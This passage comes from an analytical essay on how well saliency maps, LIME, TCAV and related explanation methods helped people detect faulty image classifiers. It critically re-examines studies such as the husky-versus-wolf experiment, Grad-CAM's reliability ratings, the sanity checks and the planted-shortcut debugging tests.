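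The doubt is justified about LIME's pictures, but not about whether the 2016 classifier relied on snow. The classifier in the *LIMEtree* test gave probabilities for breeds such as Siberian husky, chihuahua and Eskimo dog, so it was not the logistic regression that Ribeiro and colleagues had trained to fail. Ribeiro and colleagues' check on 60 photos is independent evidence that the logistic regression followed the snow. And if a removed patch of snow still looks like snow, LIME should give it too little weight, not too much. Someone who uses LIME with an unsuitable fill colour may therefore never see the snow highlighted, and so miss the shortcut.

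For the bachelor's thesis *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (Utrecht University, 2023), van Busschbach rebuilt the classifier and the explanations but did not repeat the experiment with people. The new classifier was a logistic regression trained on 20 photos with the same bias, but without the Inception features. It misclassified three of ten test photos that also had the bias, so it was not purely a snow detector. LIME still marked mostly white patches in the lower half of a wolf photo and of a photo of a husky in snow, along with one patch on the wolf's leg. But van Busschbach found that the explanations depended heavily on the settings for sampling the altered images. The 2016 students saw only one explanation per photo, so they could not tell whether another run would have looked the same.

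### How later accounts retell the experiment

The experiment has become a standard example, but later accounts differ on which model it used. Adebayo and colleagues write that Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an Inception-V3 model relied on snow to identify wolves. Colin and colleagues say that the original model was InceptionV1, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats this. The 2016 paper refers only to "Google's pre-trained Inception neural network" and cites the paper that introduced the first version.

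Leaving out the logistic regression matters more than the version number. Inception supplied features from an early layer, and the logistic regression used them to make every prediction. Someone who reads only the short version could conclude that a widely used image network, trained on a huge collection of photos, mistakes dogs for wolves when there is snow. The experiment provides no evidence for that, because it didn't use Inception's own predictions. Other networks may well rely on backgrounds, but a classifier trained on 20 selected photos can't show how common the problem is.

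Some popular accounts present the planted defect as an accident. In July 2017 Sameer Singh, one of the inventors of LIME, described the classifier in a talk. UCI Applied Innovation, a unit of his university, reported that one of his students had created it in a few hours and that it "seemed to work—at first". A shorter version on the website of UCI's computer science school, *Husky or wolf?* (2017), opens with the same anecdote. Neither version mentions that the team had selected the photos to make the classifier fail.

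*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, cites another example from June 2017, an article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk in which a neural network "learned incorrectly" that wolves stand on snow and dogs on grass. The essay compares this with the old, probably untrue story of a military network that was meant to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather or the time of day. It also quotes the LIME paper, where Ribeiro and colleagues say they "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to see whether people would notice.

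Researchers have also misreported details of the test. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, correctly describe the bias as deliberate and point out that it was obvious and the task very simple. They doubt that the result would carry over to networks that distinguish many classes. But they also write that the participants first saw ten incorrect predictions, when eight of the ten were correct. This error makes the initial trust look absurd, although the ten students who trusted the classifier had some reason to, having seen it get most of its predictions right.

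*Identifying Spurious Correlations and Correcting them with an Explanation-based Learning* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2022) gives another version of the experiment, which omits LIME and the students. It says that Ribeiro and colleagues created test images to trick the model, then identified the shortcut from the pictures it misclassified. This description is wrong, but the two errors could reveal the shortcut, as shown by the 12 students who mentioned snow in the first round.

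LIME's inventors kept that number in their own slides. At a workshop in November 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues showed a chart of both outcomes before and after the explanations, labelled "out of 27", under the question "Did ML experts notice it?". Guestrin (2022) used the same comparison in slides for a machine-learning course at Stanford. The word "experts" overstates the training of students who may have taken only one graduate course, but the chart does show that nearly half of them had thought of the snow before they saw LIME's explanations.

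## Grad-CAM: judging which of two networks is more reliable (2017)

The students in the husky experiment judged a single bad classifier, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues asked people to compare two networks, one more accurate than the other. They ran two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, workers named the object a display was meant to explain, and in the second they rated which network was more reliable. The researchers also used heatmaps themselves to find a gender bias in a classifier of doctors and nurses.

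The two networks were AlexNet, from 2012, and VGG-16, a deeper network from 2014. The researchers fine-tuned both, which means they trained the finished networks further on new data, in this case PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of everyday photos labelled with 20 categories such as person, cat and bicycle.

Workers saw Guided Grad-CAM, never the coarse Grad-CAM heatmap alone. Many developers now use only the coarse heatmap, which the two studies didn't directly test.

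### Naming the object that a display explains

If a photo contains a cat and a dog, an explanation of "cat" should look different from an explanation of "dog". To test this, Selvaraju and colleagues picked photos with exactly two labelled categories and made displays that each explained one category. They compared four methods: Guided Backpropagation, a related older method called Deconvolution, and each of these multiplied with the Grad-CAM heatmap. They applied each method to 90 pairs of a photo and a category, which produced 360 displays. They collected nine ratings for each display from 43 workers, who gave about 75 ratings each on average.

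Workers had to say which of two object categories the display showed. In a shorter workshop paper, Selvaraju and colleagues say the options were the two categories in the photo, so a worker who guessed would be right half the time.

| Display | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The full paper also gives 61.23% for Deconvolution combined with Grad-CAM, yet it ranks Guided Grad-CAM first among the four methods, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

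Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM improved performance by 16.79 percentage points, the gap between the first and third rows. About a third of that gap comes from workers with Guided Backpropagation scoring below the 50% expected from guessing. Workers with Guided Grad-CAM scored 11 points above that level. If workers guessed whenever they didn't recognise the category, they recognised it in only about 22% of cases, and correct guesses on half of the other 78% would bring the total to 61%.

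The score below 50% may have a simple explanation. Guided Backpropagation pictures hardly depend on the chosen category, so workers probably named the more conspicuous object and were wrong whenever the picture was meant to explain the other one. Chance could also account for much of the shortfall. Each method received 810 ratings, but nine people rated each picture and would often make the same mistake on a confusing one, so these ratings carry less information than ratings of 810 separate pictures would.

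The study supports the modest claim that multiplying by the Grad-CAM heatmap makes a picture more specific to one category. A display needs this property to explain why a network answered "cat" and not "dog". But workers could succeed by recognising a cat in what remained of the photo, without learning anything about how the network recognises cats.

### Rating two networks that gave the same answer

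The second study comes closer to the decision a developer has to make. Its 54 workers saw a display from AlexNet, one from VGG-16 and the category that both networks had predicted. They rated the networks' relative reliability on a five-point scale. A score of +2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, +1 that it was slightly more reliable and 0 that the two were equally reliable, while negative scores meant the same for AlexNet. Each network appeared first about half the time.

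VGG-16 performs much better than AlexNet, with a mean average precision of 79.09 versus 69.20. Average precision measures how well a network ranks photos that contain a category above those that don't, and the mean is taken over all categories.

The best feature of the design is that Selvaraju and colleagues used only photos that both networks had classified correctly. Workers saw the same photo with the same correct prediction for both networks, so only the displays could give them a reason to prefer one. If they had also seen photos that AlexNet got wrong and VGG-16 got right, they could have picked the better network by counting mistakes, and the displays might have contributed nothing. The ten husky and wolf photos in the LIME study included two mistakes that participants could see without the explanations.

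The design also makes up for much of the lack of a comparison group that saw no explanations. People shown only the same answer from two unnamed networks would have had no grounds for preferring either one. Their average rating should have been close to zero because the researchers varied the networks' positions.

The averages were well above zero, at 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation, so workers did favour the more accurate network based on the displays. The difference between the two methods is much less impressive, because Guided Backpropagation produced nearly four fifths of Guided Grad-CAM's effect even though it had just failed to show workers which object it was explaining.

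Selvaraju and colleagues correctly describe 1.27 as closer to "clearly more reliable" than the other method's score, but it is still nearer to "slightly". In the workshop paper, they drop the qualification and write that people scored VGG-16 as clearly more reliable. Neither paper gives a standard error, a significance test or the number of photos, so readers can't tell whether the difference of 0.27 is more than noise.

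The average also doesn't show how often people chose the wrong network. A mean of 1.27 is possible if every rating favoured VGG-16, most of them slightly, but also if as many as 24% favoured AlexNet and the rest were all +2. A count of the workers who preferred each network would have been easier to compare with the 89% in the LIME experiment on newsgroup posts.

### Why one pair of networks is not enough

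Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that their display can help users place trust in a model that generalises better. This claim is about networks in general, but the study compared only one pair of models, as did the LIME experiment on newsgroup posts. Even if the attractiveness of a network's displays had nothing to do with its accuracy, the more accurate network in a single pair would have the more attractive displays half the time.

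The first layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 also differ in a way that could directly affect the pictures. AlexNet's filters are 11 pixels wide and move across the photo four pixels at a time, while VGG-16's are three pixels wide and move one pixel at a time. A signal sent back through AlexNet's first layer will therefore tend to produce a rougher picture, however well the network has learned its categories. A difference in sharpness can't come from the Grad-CAM part, because its grid is equally coarse for both networks. Workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its pictures were cleaner, and been right because the better network happened to produce the cleaner pictures.

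The researchers could have separated the two explanations by comparing networks with the same architecture but different accuracy, for instance with one trained on fewer photos or on partly wrong labels. They could also have looked for pairs in which the less accurate network produced the sharper pictures. If workers still chose the more accurate network, the displays would have to contain information about what the networks had learned. Other researchers later returned to the model-choice task and included people who saw no explanations.

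Selvaraju and colleagues report another result that should make users careful about trusting a network because its heatmaps look sensible. They imperceptibly altered a photo of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 was more than 99.99% certain that it showed an airliner. They then generated Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" (the dog breed) and "tiger cat", to which the network now gave almost no probability. The maps still marked the dog and the cat correctly. The researchers present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust, which is useful for finding objects, but it also means that a well-placed map can come from a network that has misclassified the photo. The workers in the rating study saw maps for the predicted category, so they did not face this exact problem.

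### Randomised weights and edge detectors

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the pictures depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, destroying its ability to classify. If a method explains what the network has learned, its pictures should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

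The researchers did this with Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the maps before and after by eye and with several similarity measures, such as the rank correlation between pixel values. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, however much of the network the researchers had randomised. Randomising one layer at a time and leaving the others intact also had almost no effect on the maps from the two guided methods.

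Grad-CAM did not pass on every measure. On SSIM, which measures similarity in local structure, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two guided methods did.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. A large enough network can memorise such labels, and theirs got more than 95% of them right while doing no better than chance on new images. Grad-CAM's maps for this network were more broken up than those for one trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation's pictures also changed somewhat, but they still marked most of the digit as relevant, and a person could easily have found them plausible.

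The pictures look plausible because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in brightness and uses no trained model at all. Adebayo and colleagues show how edges can appear in a very small network. It slides one filter of three by three weights over a gray image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Write $s$ for the total, $w_{km}$ for the filter's weights and $a_{ij}$ for a switch that is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 where it is negative. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

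$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

In an even patch of sky, the nine switches around each pixel are all the same, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At the outline of a bird, some switches are on and others are off, which changes the gradient, so the outline stands out even if the weights are random. Plain gradients also show this effect in the tiny network, although they passed the tests on the larger networks.

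The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that Guided Grad-CAM fails because the Guided Backpropagation picture is one of the factors multiplied to produce it. The book calls both methods essentially edge detectors.

Researchers have since questioned how much the test proves. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated it and found that the two guided methods failed again, but that the results depend on how the weights are randomised. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the comparison between the trained and randomised networks. On tasks designed to remove this influence, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients did equally well. The 2018 failure may therefore be due partly to the images, not only the method.

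Adebayo and colleagues did not test AlexNet or VGG-16 or ask anyone to rate a network, so applying their checks to the reliability ratings is an inference. If the result carries over, a VGG-16 with random weights in its upper layers would produce nearly the same Guided Backpropagation pictures as the trained one. Workers might then have rated this useless network as more reliable than AlexNet too. The average of 1.00 would largely reflect the architecture and the photos, and very little of what VGG-16 had learned about people or bicycles.

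The additional 0.27 for Guided Grad-CAM could be different, because the Grad-CAM factor did respond to the weights. Selvaraju and colleagues have some separate evidence that this factor adds information about the model. They covered patches of 2,510 photos, measured how the network's score changed, and compared the results with each method's maps. The rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM alone and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. All three are low, but the two methods that use Grad-CAM scored higher, as expected if it adds information. The extra 0.27 might still have a simpler cause, such as less background clutter in the pictures. Including a randomised VGG-16 in the rating study would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

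### Doctors and nurses

The third piece of evidence in the Grad-CAM paper is a network that learned a shortcut from its training data. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 to tell apart the top 250 results for "doctor" and for "nurse" from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set with a more even balance of men and women.

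Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. The network also misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers checked the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added images of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on the more balanced test rose to 90%. In the examples they show, the heatmaps had moved from faces to white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms.

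This demonstration had no participants. The people who invented the method and trained the network read the heatmaps themselves. The paper's conclusion obscures this by listing the identification of biases in datasets among the things that "extensive human studies" revealed.

The retraining is still a strength because it tests the diagnosis. If the gender imbalance had been harmless, correcting it should not have helped. The class sizes also stayed constant, so the second network didn't improve simply because it had more images to learn from. But the paper doesn't give the size of the test set. A rise from 82% to 90% could easily be luck on 100 images but would be hard to attribute to luck on 500.

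The biased network had also learned a good deal besides gender. A rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for about 86% of the search results, but for only 50% of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each class. The biased network's accuracy was 82%, much closer to the retrained network's 90% than to 50%.

The heatmaps' contribution is less clear. Counting the men and women in the 500 search results would have revealed the imbalance before any network was trained. Counting doesn't show whether a network uses the imbalance, but a table of its errors by gender does, and the predictions already included female doctors misclassified as nurses. A bright patch over a face could mean that the network responds to gender, but also to age, glasses or surgical caps, so the researchers needed the errors and the counts to identify gender as the cause.

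As with the newsgroup words, an explanation may still help a developer narrow the search when nobody knows what to count. The 500 photos probably also differed between the classes in background, lighting, clothing and pose, and a developer who sees a map that is bright over faces can start there. Here, though, gender was an obvious thing to check, and the researchers had a gender-balanced test set. The paper doesn't say whether they assembled it before or after they looked at the heatmaps. A fair trial of the method would compare developers who see the heatmaps with developers who see only the images, predictions and errors.

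The new heatmaps don't prove that the retrained network used no shortcuts. Short sleeves seem a more acceptable sign of a nurse than a woman's face, but a network that relies on them may mislabel doctors who wear short-sleeved scrubs.

### From reliability ratings to votes for a map

In the rating study, one network was more accurate than the other, so workers' judgments could be right or wrong. Researchers who proposed successors to Grad-CAM kept the word "trust", but their studies had no correct answer.

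In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) introduced a method meant to produce heatmaps that cover whole objects and every copy of an object in a photo, whereas Grad-CAM often marks only parts. Their method replaces Grad-CAM's plain average of the gradients with a weighted one. To evaluate human trust, they showed 250 photos from five ImageNet classes to 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning. Each photo came with its class name and unlabeled heatmaps from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. The participants picked the map they felt best described the object, or answered "same".

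Each photo counted as one point, split in proportion to its 13 votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23. Grad-CAM++ received about two thirds of the votes that expressed a preference. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that their method inspires greater trust in the model.

The participants had not answered a question about the model, because both maps explained the same prediction by the same VGG-16 network and there was no better network to identify. The researchers had also chosen five classes on which this network did extremely well, so participants had no faulty predictions to distrust. The question favoured the method that covers more of the object, as Grad-CAM++ was designed to do. A hand-drawn outline of the object might have beaten both methods without containing any information about the network.

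The vote could even favour the wrong map when a classifier relies on a shortcut. For the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow, a map that highlights the snow would be correct, but people asked to choose the map that best describes the wolf would pick one that highlights the wolf.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues separately tested whether the maps fit the network. They dimmed each photo according to its map, leaving mainly the highlighted regions visible, and measured how much confidence the network lost. The average loss on ImageNet was 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. This is better evidence than the votes because it depends on the network's behaviour. But a map that highlights a larger area leaves more of the photo visible, which could account for part of Grad-CAM++'s advantage.

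Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) repeated the vote in *SS-CAM* with ten people, 250 photos and six kinds of map. SS-CAM is a smoothed heatmap method with two versions. The participants, who again had no background in the field, chose the map that better explained the object in the photo.

| Map | Share of votes | Average loss of confidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SS-CAM, second version | 20.60% | 90.17% |
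| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 16.84% | 90.92% |
| Score-CAM | 14.92% | 90.07% |
| SS-CAM, first version | 14.60% | 89.01% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14.44% | 89.76% |
| Grad-CAM | 9.76% | 89.69% |
| Not sure | 8.84% | |

Wang and colleagues report the votes as "human trust evaluations" and conclude that their method is clearly superior. Its second version came first with about a fifth of the votes, but an even split among the six maps would have given each about 15%. The right-hand column comes from a separate test on 2,000 photos, similar to the one for Grad-CAM++. The differences on that test are tiny, and they don't match the ranking by votes. Grad-CAM, the least popular map, did slightly better than the most popular one.

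## Planted shortcuts: captions, backgrounds and hospital tags (2018 to 2023)

Other researchers asked participants questions that had a right answer, unlike the votes for Grad-CAM++ and SS-CAM. They planted a shortcut in the training photos, tested whether the network had learned it, and then asked people what the network relied on or whether it was ready for use. Participants also judged networks or classes for which the planted feature made little difference, so the researchers could check for false alarms.

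### Captions written into photos

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), presented at a machine-learning conference in 2018, reported the earliest of these experiments and introduced a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV estimates how much a whole class depends on a concept the user picks, such as stripes for the class "zebra", rather than explaining one photo at a time.

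The user collects some photos that show the concept and some random ones. TCAV runs them all through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The vector $v_C$ at right angles to the dividing boundary points towards the concept $C$. For each photo $x$ of class $k$, TCAV then works out whether a small step in this direction would raise the class score:

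$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the photo's activations at that layer and $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for class $k$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photos for which $S_{C,k}(x)$ is positive. If a step towards "striped" raised the zebra score in 90 of 100 zebra photos, the TCAV score would be 0.9. Any collection of photos, even a meaningless one, produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random photos, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

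"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" compared TCAV with heatmaps on networks whose behaviour the researchers knew. They wrote captions into photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions, or noise. With 0% noise, the caption always named the object, so a network could read the word and ignore the rest of the photo. With 100% noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced every correct caption.

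A reliable caption makes a shortcut possible, but a network may not use it, so the researchers tested the networks on photos without captions. Accuracy for cabs was high whatever the noise level in training, so the networks had learned to recognise cabs from the photo. For cucumbers, accuracy rose with the noise level, which suggests that networks trained with more reliable captions had come to depend on them. Kim and colleagues rightly call this an approximate ground truth, because a network that can recognise a cab without a caption may still use the caption when there is one. The only clear case is the network trained with random captions, which had no reason to use them because they contained no information about the object.

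Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then used two kinds of heatmap, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, to judge the 0%-noise and 100%-noise networks. (Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photo.) Each worker saw only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and heatmap. In each task, the worker looked at four photos with their heatmaps, rated the importance of the image and the caption on separate ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence.

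The workers rated the right one as more important in 52% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Fifty workers with six tasks each make 300 judgements. Even if these were all independent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 58%, so a large benefit is very unlikely.

Results also varied across the 12 conditions behind the average, which combined two networks, three classes and two kinds of heatmap. In more than half of them, workers saw no significant difference between image and caption or favoured the wrong one. They got it right in some conditions, but whenever one kind of heatmap led them to the right answer, the other did not, so a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which to believe. Confidence doesn't help users decide either, since workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

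In the cab photos, workers wrongly rated the caption as more important for the network with perfect captions, which recognised cabs well without it. They saw no difference for the network with random captions. The heatmaps may have misled them, or they may have assumed that a word naming the object must matter. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations because no group rated the same photos without heatmaps.

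Kim and colleagues contrast this result with TCAV, whose scores closely followed the approximate truth. The comparison favours TCAV, because the researchers checked its scores against the truth themselves and asked workers to interpret only the heatmaps. People might misread TCAV scores too. To use TCAV, the researchers also had to choose "caption" as a concept, which they could do because they had written the captions.

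### Backgrounds behind birds and dogs

A heatmap can fail because it doesn't mark the shortcut or because people don't draw the right conclusion from it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined these two failures separately in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020).

For the first step, they cut birds and dogs out of photos, put all the birds on a sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the network labelled 97% of them as the animal paired with that background in training, so it had clearly learned the shortcut.

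The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods, including LIME, with an ideal map that marks the whole background and none of the animal. They scored the match with SSIM, the similarity measure from the 2018 sanity checks. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. A second, more lenient ideal map was each method's own map for the empty background, with the animal's outline blanked out. Against this map, every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, while a map of random noise scored almost zero.

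The maps marked the background, but the scores can't prove that this was because the network relied on it. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.82 on the lenient measure, although it had failed the sanity checks. Like an edge detector, it might mark bamboo stalks whether or not a network used them. To rule this out, the researchers needed to make the same comparison for a sound network, which they did in their next paper.

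For the second step, 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They judged classifiers for ten dog breeds, not the network for birds and dogs. In the version with the shortcut, each breed had its own background, such as snow behind every Great Pyrenees and blue sky behind every Chihuahua. Participants looked at photos of four breeds at a time, with the predictions and one kind of heatmap. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

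| Heatmap | Sound model: median (mean) | Model with background shortcut: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was two points lower for the faulty model. With Integrated Gradients, participants rated both models about the same, and the faulty one slightly higher on average. Yet Integrated Gradients had scored 0.85 on the lenient measure, slightly above the other two methods at 0.83. The scores and ratings come from different networks, but the mismatch is typical. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of user studies with heatmaps, Müller (2024) notes that automated quality scores usually diverge from results with people.

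Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that ratings of the faulty model varied widely, that some participants still recommended it, and that participants rejected other defective models more firmly. One of these, trained on randomly assigned labels, got medians of 1 or 2. Their emphasis seems rather harsh on gradients and SmoothGrad. With those explanations, the faulty model got a median of 2, which is a clear recommendation against selling it and close to the rating of a model whose predictions were visibly wrong.

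The participants' reasons also support a more favourable reading. They could choose from four prepared answers or write their own. For the model with the shortcut, most participants shown each kind of heatmap said it did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. For the sound model, 30% of those shown gradients and 40% of those shown SmoothGrad said the heatmap highlighted the expected part. The other defective models produced wrong breed names, and participants mostly cited those as their reason. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied primarily on predictions and failed to identify defective models from the maps. That conclusion fits the models with wrong predictions, where nobody needed a map, but fits the shortcut condition less well.

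The study had no group that saw the models without explanations, so it is hard to tell what caused the two-point drop. The faulty model's test photos also had the planted backgrounds, so participants saw dogs in front of replaced scenery, while the sound model came with ordinary photos. Some participants may have become suspicious from the photos alone. The prepared answers covered only whether the labels were correct and whether the explanations were expected, so anyone who distrusted the photos would have had to write that in.

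### Tags, stripes and blur on X-rays

Every map in the 2020 test came from a photo that contained the shortcut. A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut may never look at such a photo. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues described an engineer who receives a model that relies on a hospital tag on the X-ray to detect knee arthritis, and asked whether explanations would help her discover this.

The three planted shortcuts were a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each one appeared only in the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photos of dogs. The task for the hand X-rays was to sort them into five stages of bone age, and the tag marked children before puberty.

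To establish whether a model had learned a shortcut, the researchers defined a spurious score. They took images without the shortcut that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the shortcut, and counted how many the model now assigned to that class. With $c$ for the shortcut, $j$ for the marked class and $f(x)$ for the predicted class,

$$SC_{c,j} = P\bigl(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

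where $x + c$ is the image with the shortcut added. Suppose a model assigns 100 untagged X-rays to other age groups. If 90 of them switch to "before puberty" once they have a tag, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model defective if its score was above 0.85 for one of the shortcuts, and normal if it was below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and all classes.

A model counts as normal here if the tag rarely makes it predict the wrong class, though the tag might still shift its scores. Adebayo and colleagues also acknowledge that the normal models may have learned other shortcuts in the data that nobody had planted or tested.

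With both kinds of model available, the researchers could compare maps in four ways, again using SSIM.

| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Defective model on a tagged image; ideal map that marks only the tag | The map reveals the shortcut |
| Cause for concern | Defective and normal model, both on an untagged image | Ordinary images give the user no warning |
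| False alarm | Defective and normal model, both on a tagged image | The normal model looks like the defective one |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Normal model on a tagged image; ideal map that marks only the tag | The normal model seems to rely on the tag |

Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for bone age follow.

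| Shortcut and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
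| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When a model relied on the tag and the image had one, all four methods marked it reasonably well. None of them revealed the blur. A blurred background has no outline, and a map that spreads faintly over the background doesn't show that the model relies on the image's sharpness.

The false alarms are the more troubling result. With plain gradients, the defective model's map had a similarity score of 0.65 with the ideal map, compared with 0.56 for the normal model's map. A user would have to tell these maps apart by eye, usually with only one of them to look at. On the dog photos, plain gradients gave the normal model a higher score (0.76) than the defective one (0.71).

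SSIM may exaggerate how strongly the normal model's maps marked the tag. The ideal map is blank except for the tag, so a faint map can resemble it mainly because both are nearly empty, and Adebayo and colleagues mention that the bone-age maps were quite faint. Comparing the two models is safer, because emptiness should raise both models' scores, but the scores differ only slightly for most of the methods.

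Guided Backpropagation had the highest known-signal score and also the highest false-alarm scores, which would make sense if it mostly draws edges.

The measure for unknown shortcuts is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, on images without the tag, the maps give no sign that a model relies on a shortcut. By their definition, the defective and normal models' maps should then be very similar. But the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, so the two models' maps looked quite different. Only Guided Backpropagation produced the high similarity that their conclusion implies.

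The conclusion may still be right for a simpler reason. Two sound networks trained from different random starting weights could also produce dissimilar maps, and the paper doesn't report how much the maps of such a pair differ. A difference between maps is useful only if a person can see what is wrong. The engineer has no sound version of her model for comparison, and if an X-ray has no tag, its map can't highlight one.

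The researchers also tested TCAV. It identified the tag and the stripes when they supplied example images of each as concepts, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. It did not detect the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not indicate that the model relied on something else.

### Users with and without a warning

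Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in 2020. The participants ranged from machine-learning researchers to people with no knowledge of the field. The team randomly assigned them to two groups and warned only one group about possible shortcuts.

This time the study included a condition with predictions but no explanations. The other conditions used SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, a method that lists the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk where the researchers report statistical significance.

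| Display | No warning, normal model | No warning, defective model | Warning, normal model | Warning, defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, without a warning, none of the methods led participants to reject the defective model conclusively. This is accurate, since no median rating for that model in this condition was below the midpoint of the scale. But SmoothGrad did have an effect. Participants who saw only predictions gave both the defective and the normal model a median of 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad gave the defective model a 3 and the normal model a 4. SmoothGrad made participants less willing to recommend the defective model without lowering their median rating of the normal one, which is what a useful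 explanation should do.

The effect is small, however, since a rating of 3 means that the typical participant was undecided. That might lead to further tests at a company that requires clear approval before it releases a model, but it would change nothing at one that releases models unless someone objects. Influence functions also had a median rating of 3 for the defective model, but the median for the normal model was the same, so they apparently just made people more cautious.

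The warning seems to have worked similarly for TCAV. The researchers point out that only the warned TCAV users rejected the defective model, with a median rating of 2. But these users also rated the normal model one point lower than the unwarned TCAV users did, so the gap between the two models was one point with or without the warning. Going by the medians, the warning made TCAV users stricter without helping them distinguish the models, and it didn't widen the gap for SmoothGrad either.

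Medians on a five-point scale are a crude basis for such comparisons, and the paper doesn't give the number of people behind each one. Participants who were warned but saw no explanations gave the defective model a median of 4 and the normal one a 3. This preference has no obvious cause and shows how unstable the medians can be. The table also doesn't separate the tag, the stripes and the blur, so a median of 3 could mean that SmoothGrad helped people with the tag but not with the blur.

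SmoothGrad's median for the faulty model had been 2 in the earlier study. The type of shortcut could explain the difference. A replaced background fills most of the photo, so when a map marks the background, it is easy to see that it misses the dog. A tag takes up little space, and a map can mark both the tag and the dog.

### A black border that participants knew about

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022, journal version 2023), Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues gave participants an easier task. They told people exactly which feature to look for, a black border around the photo, and asked whether it had affected the prediction.

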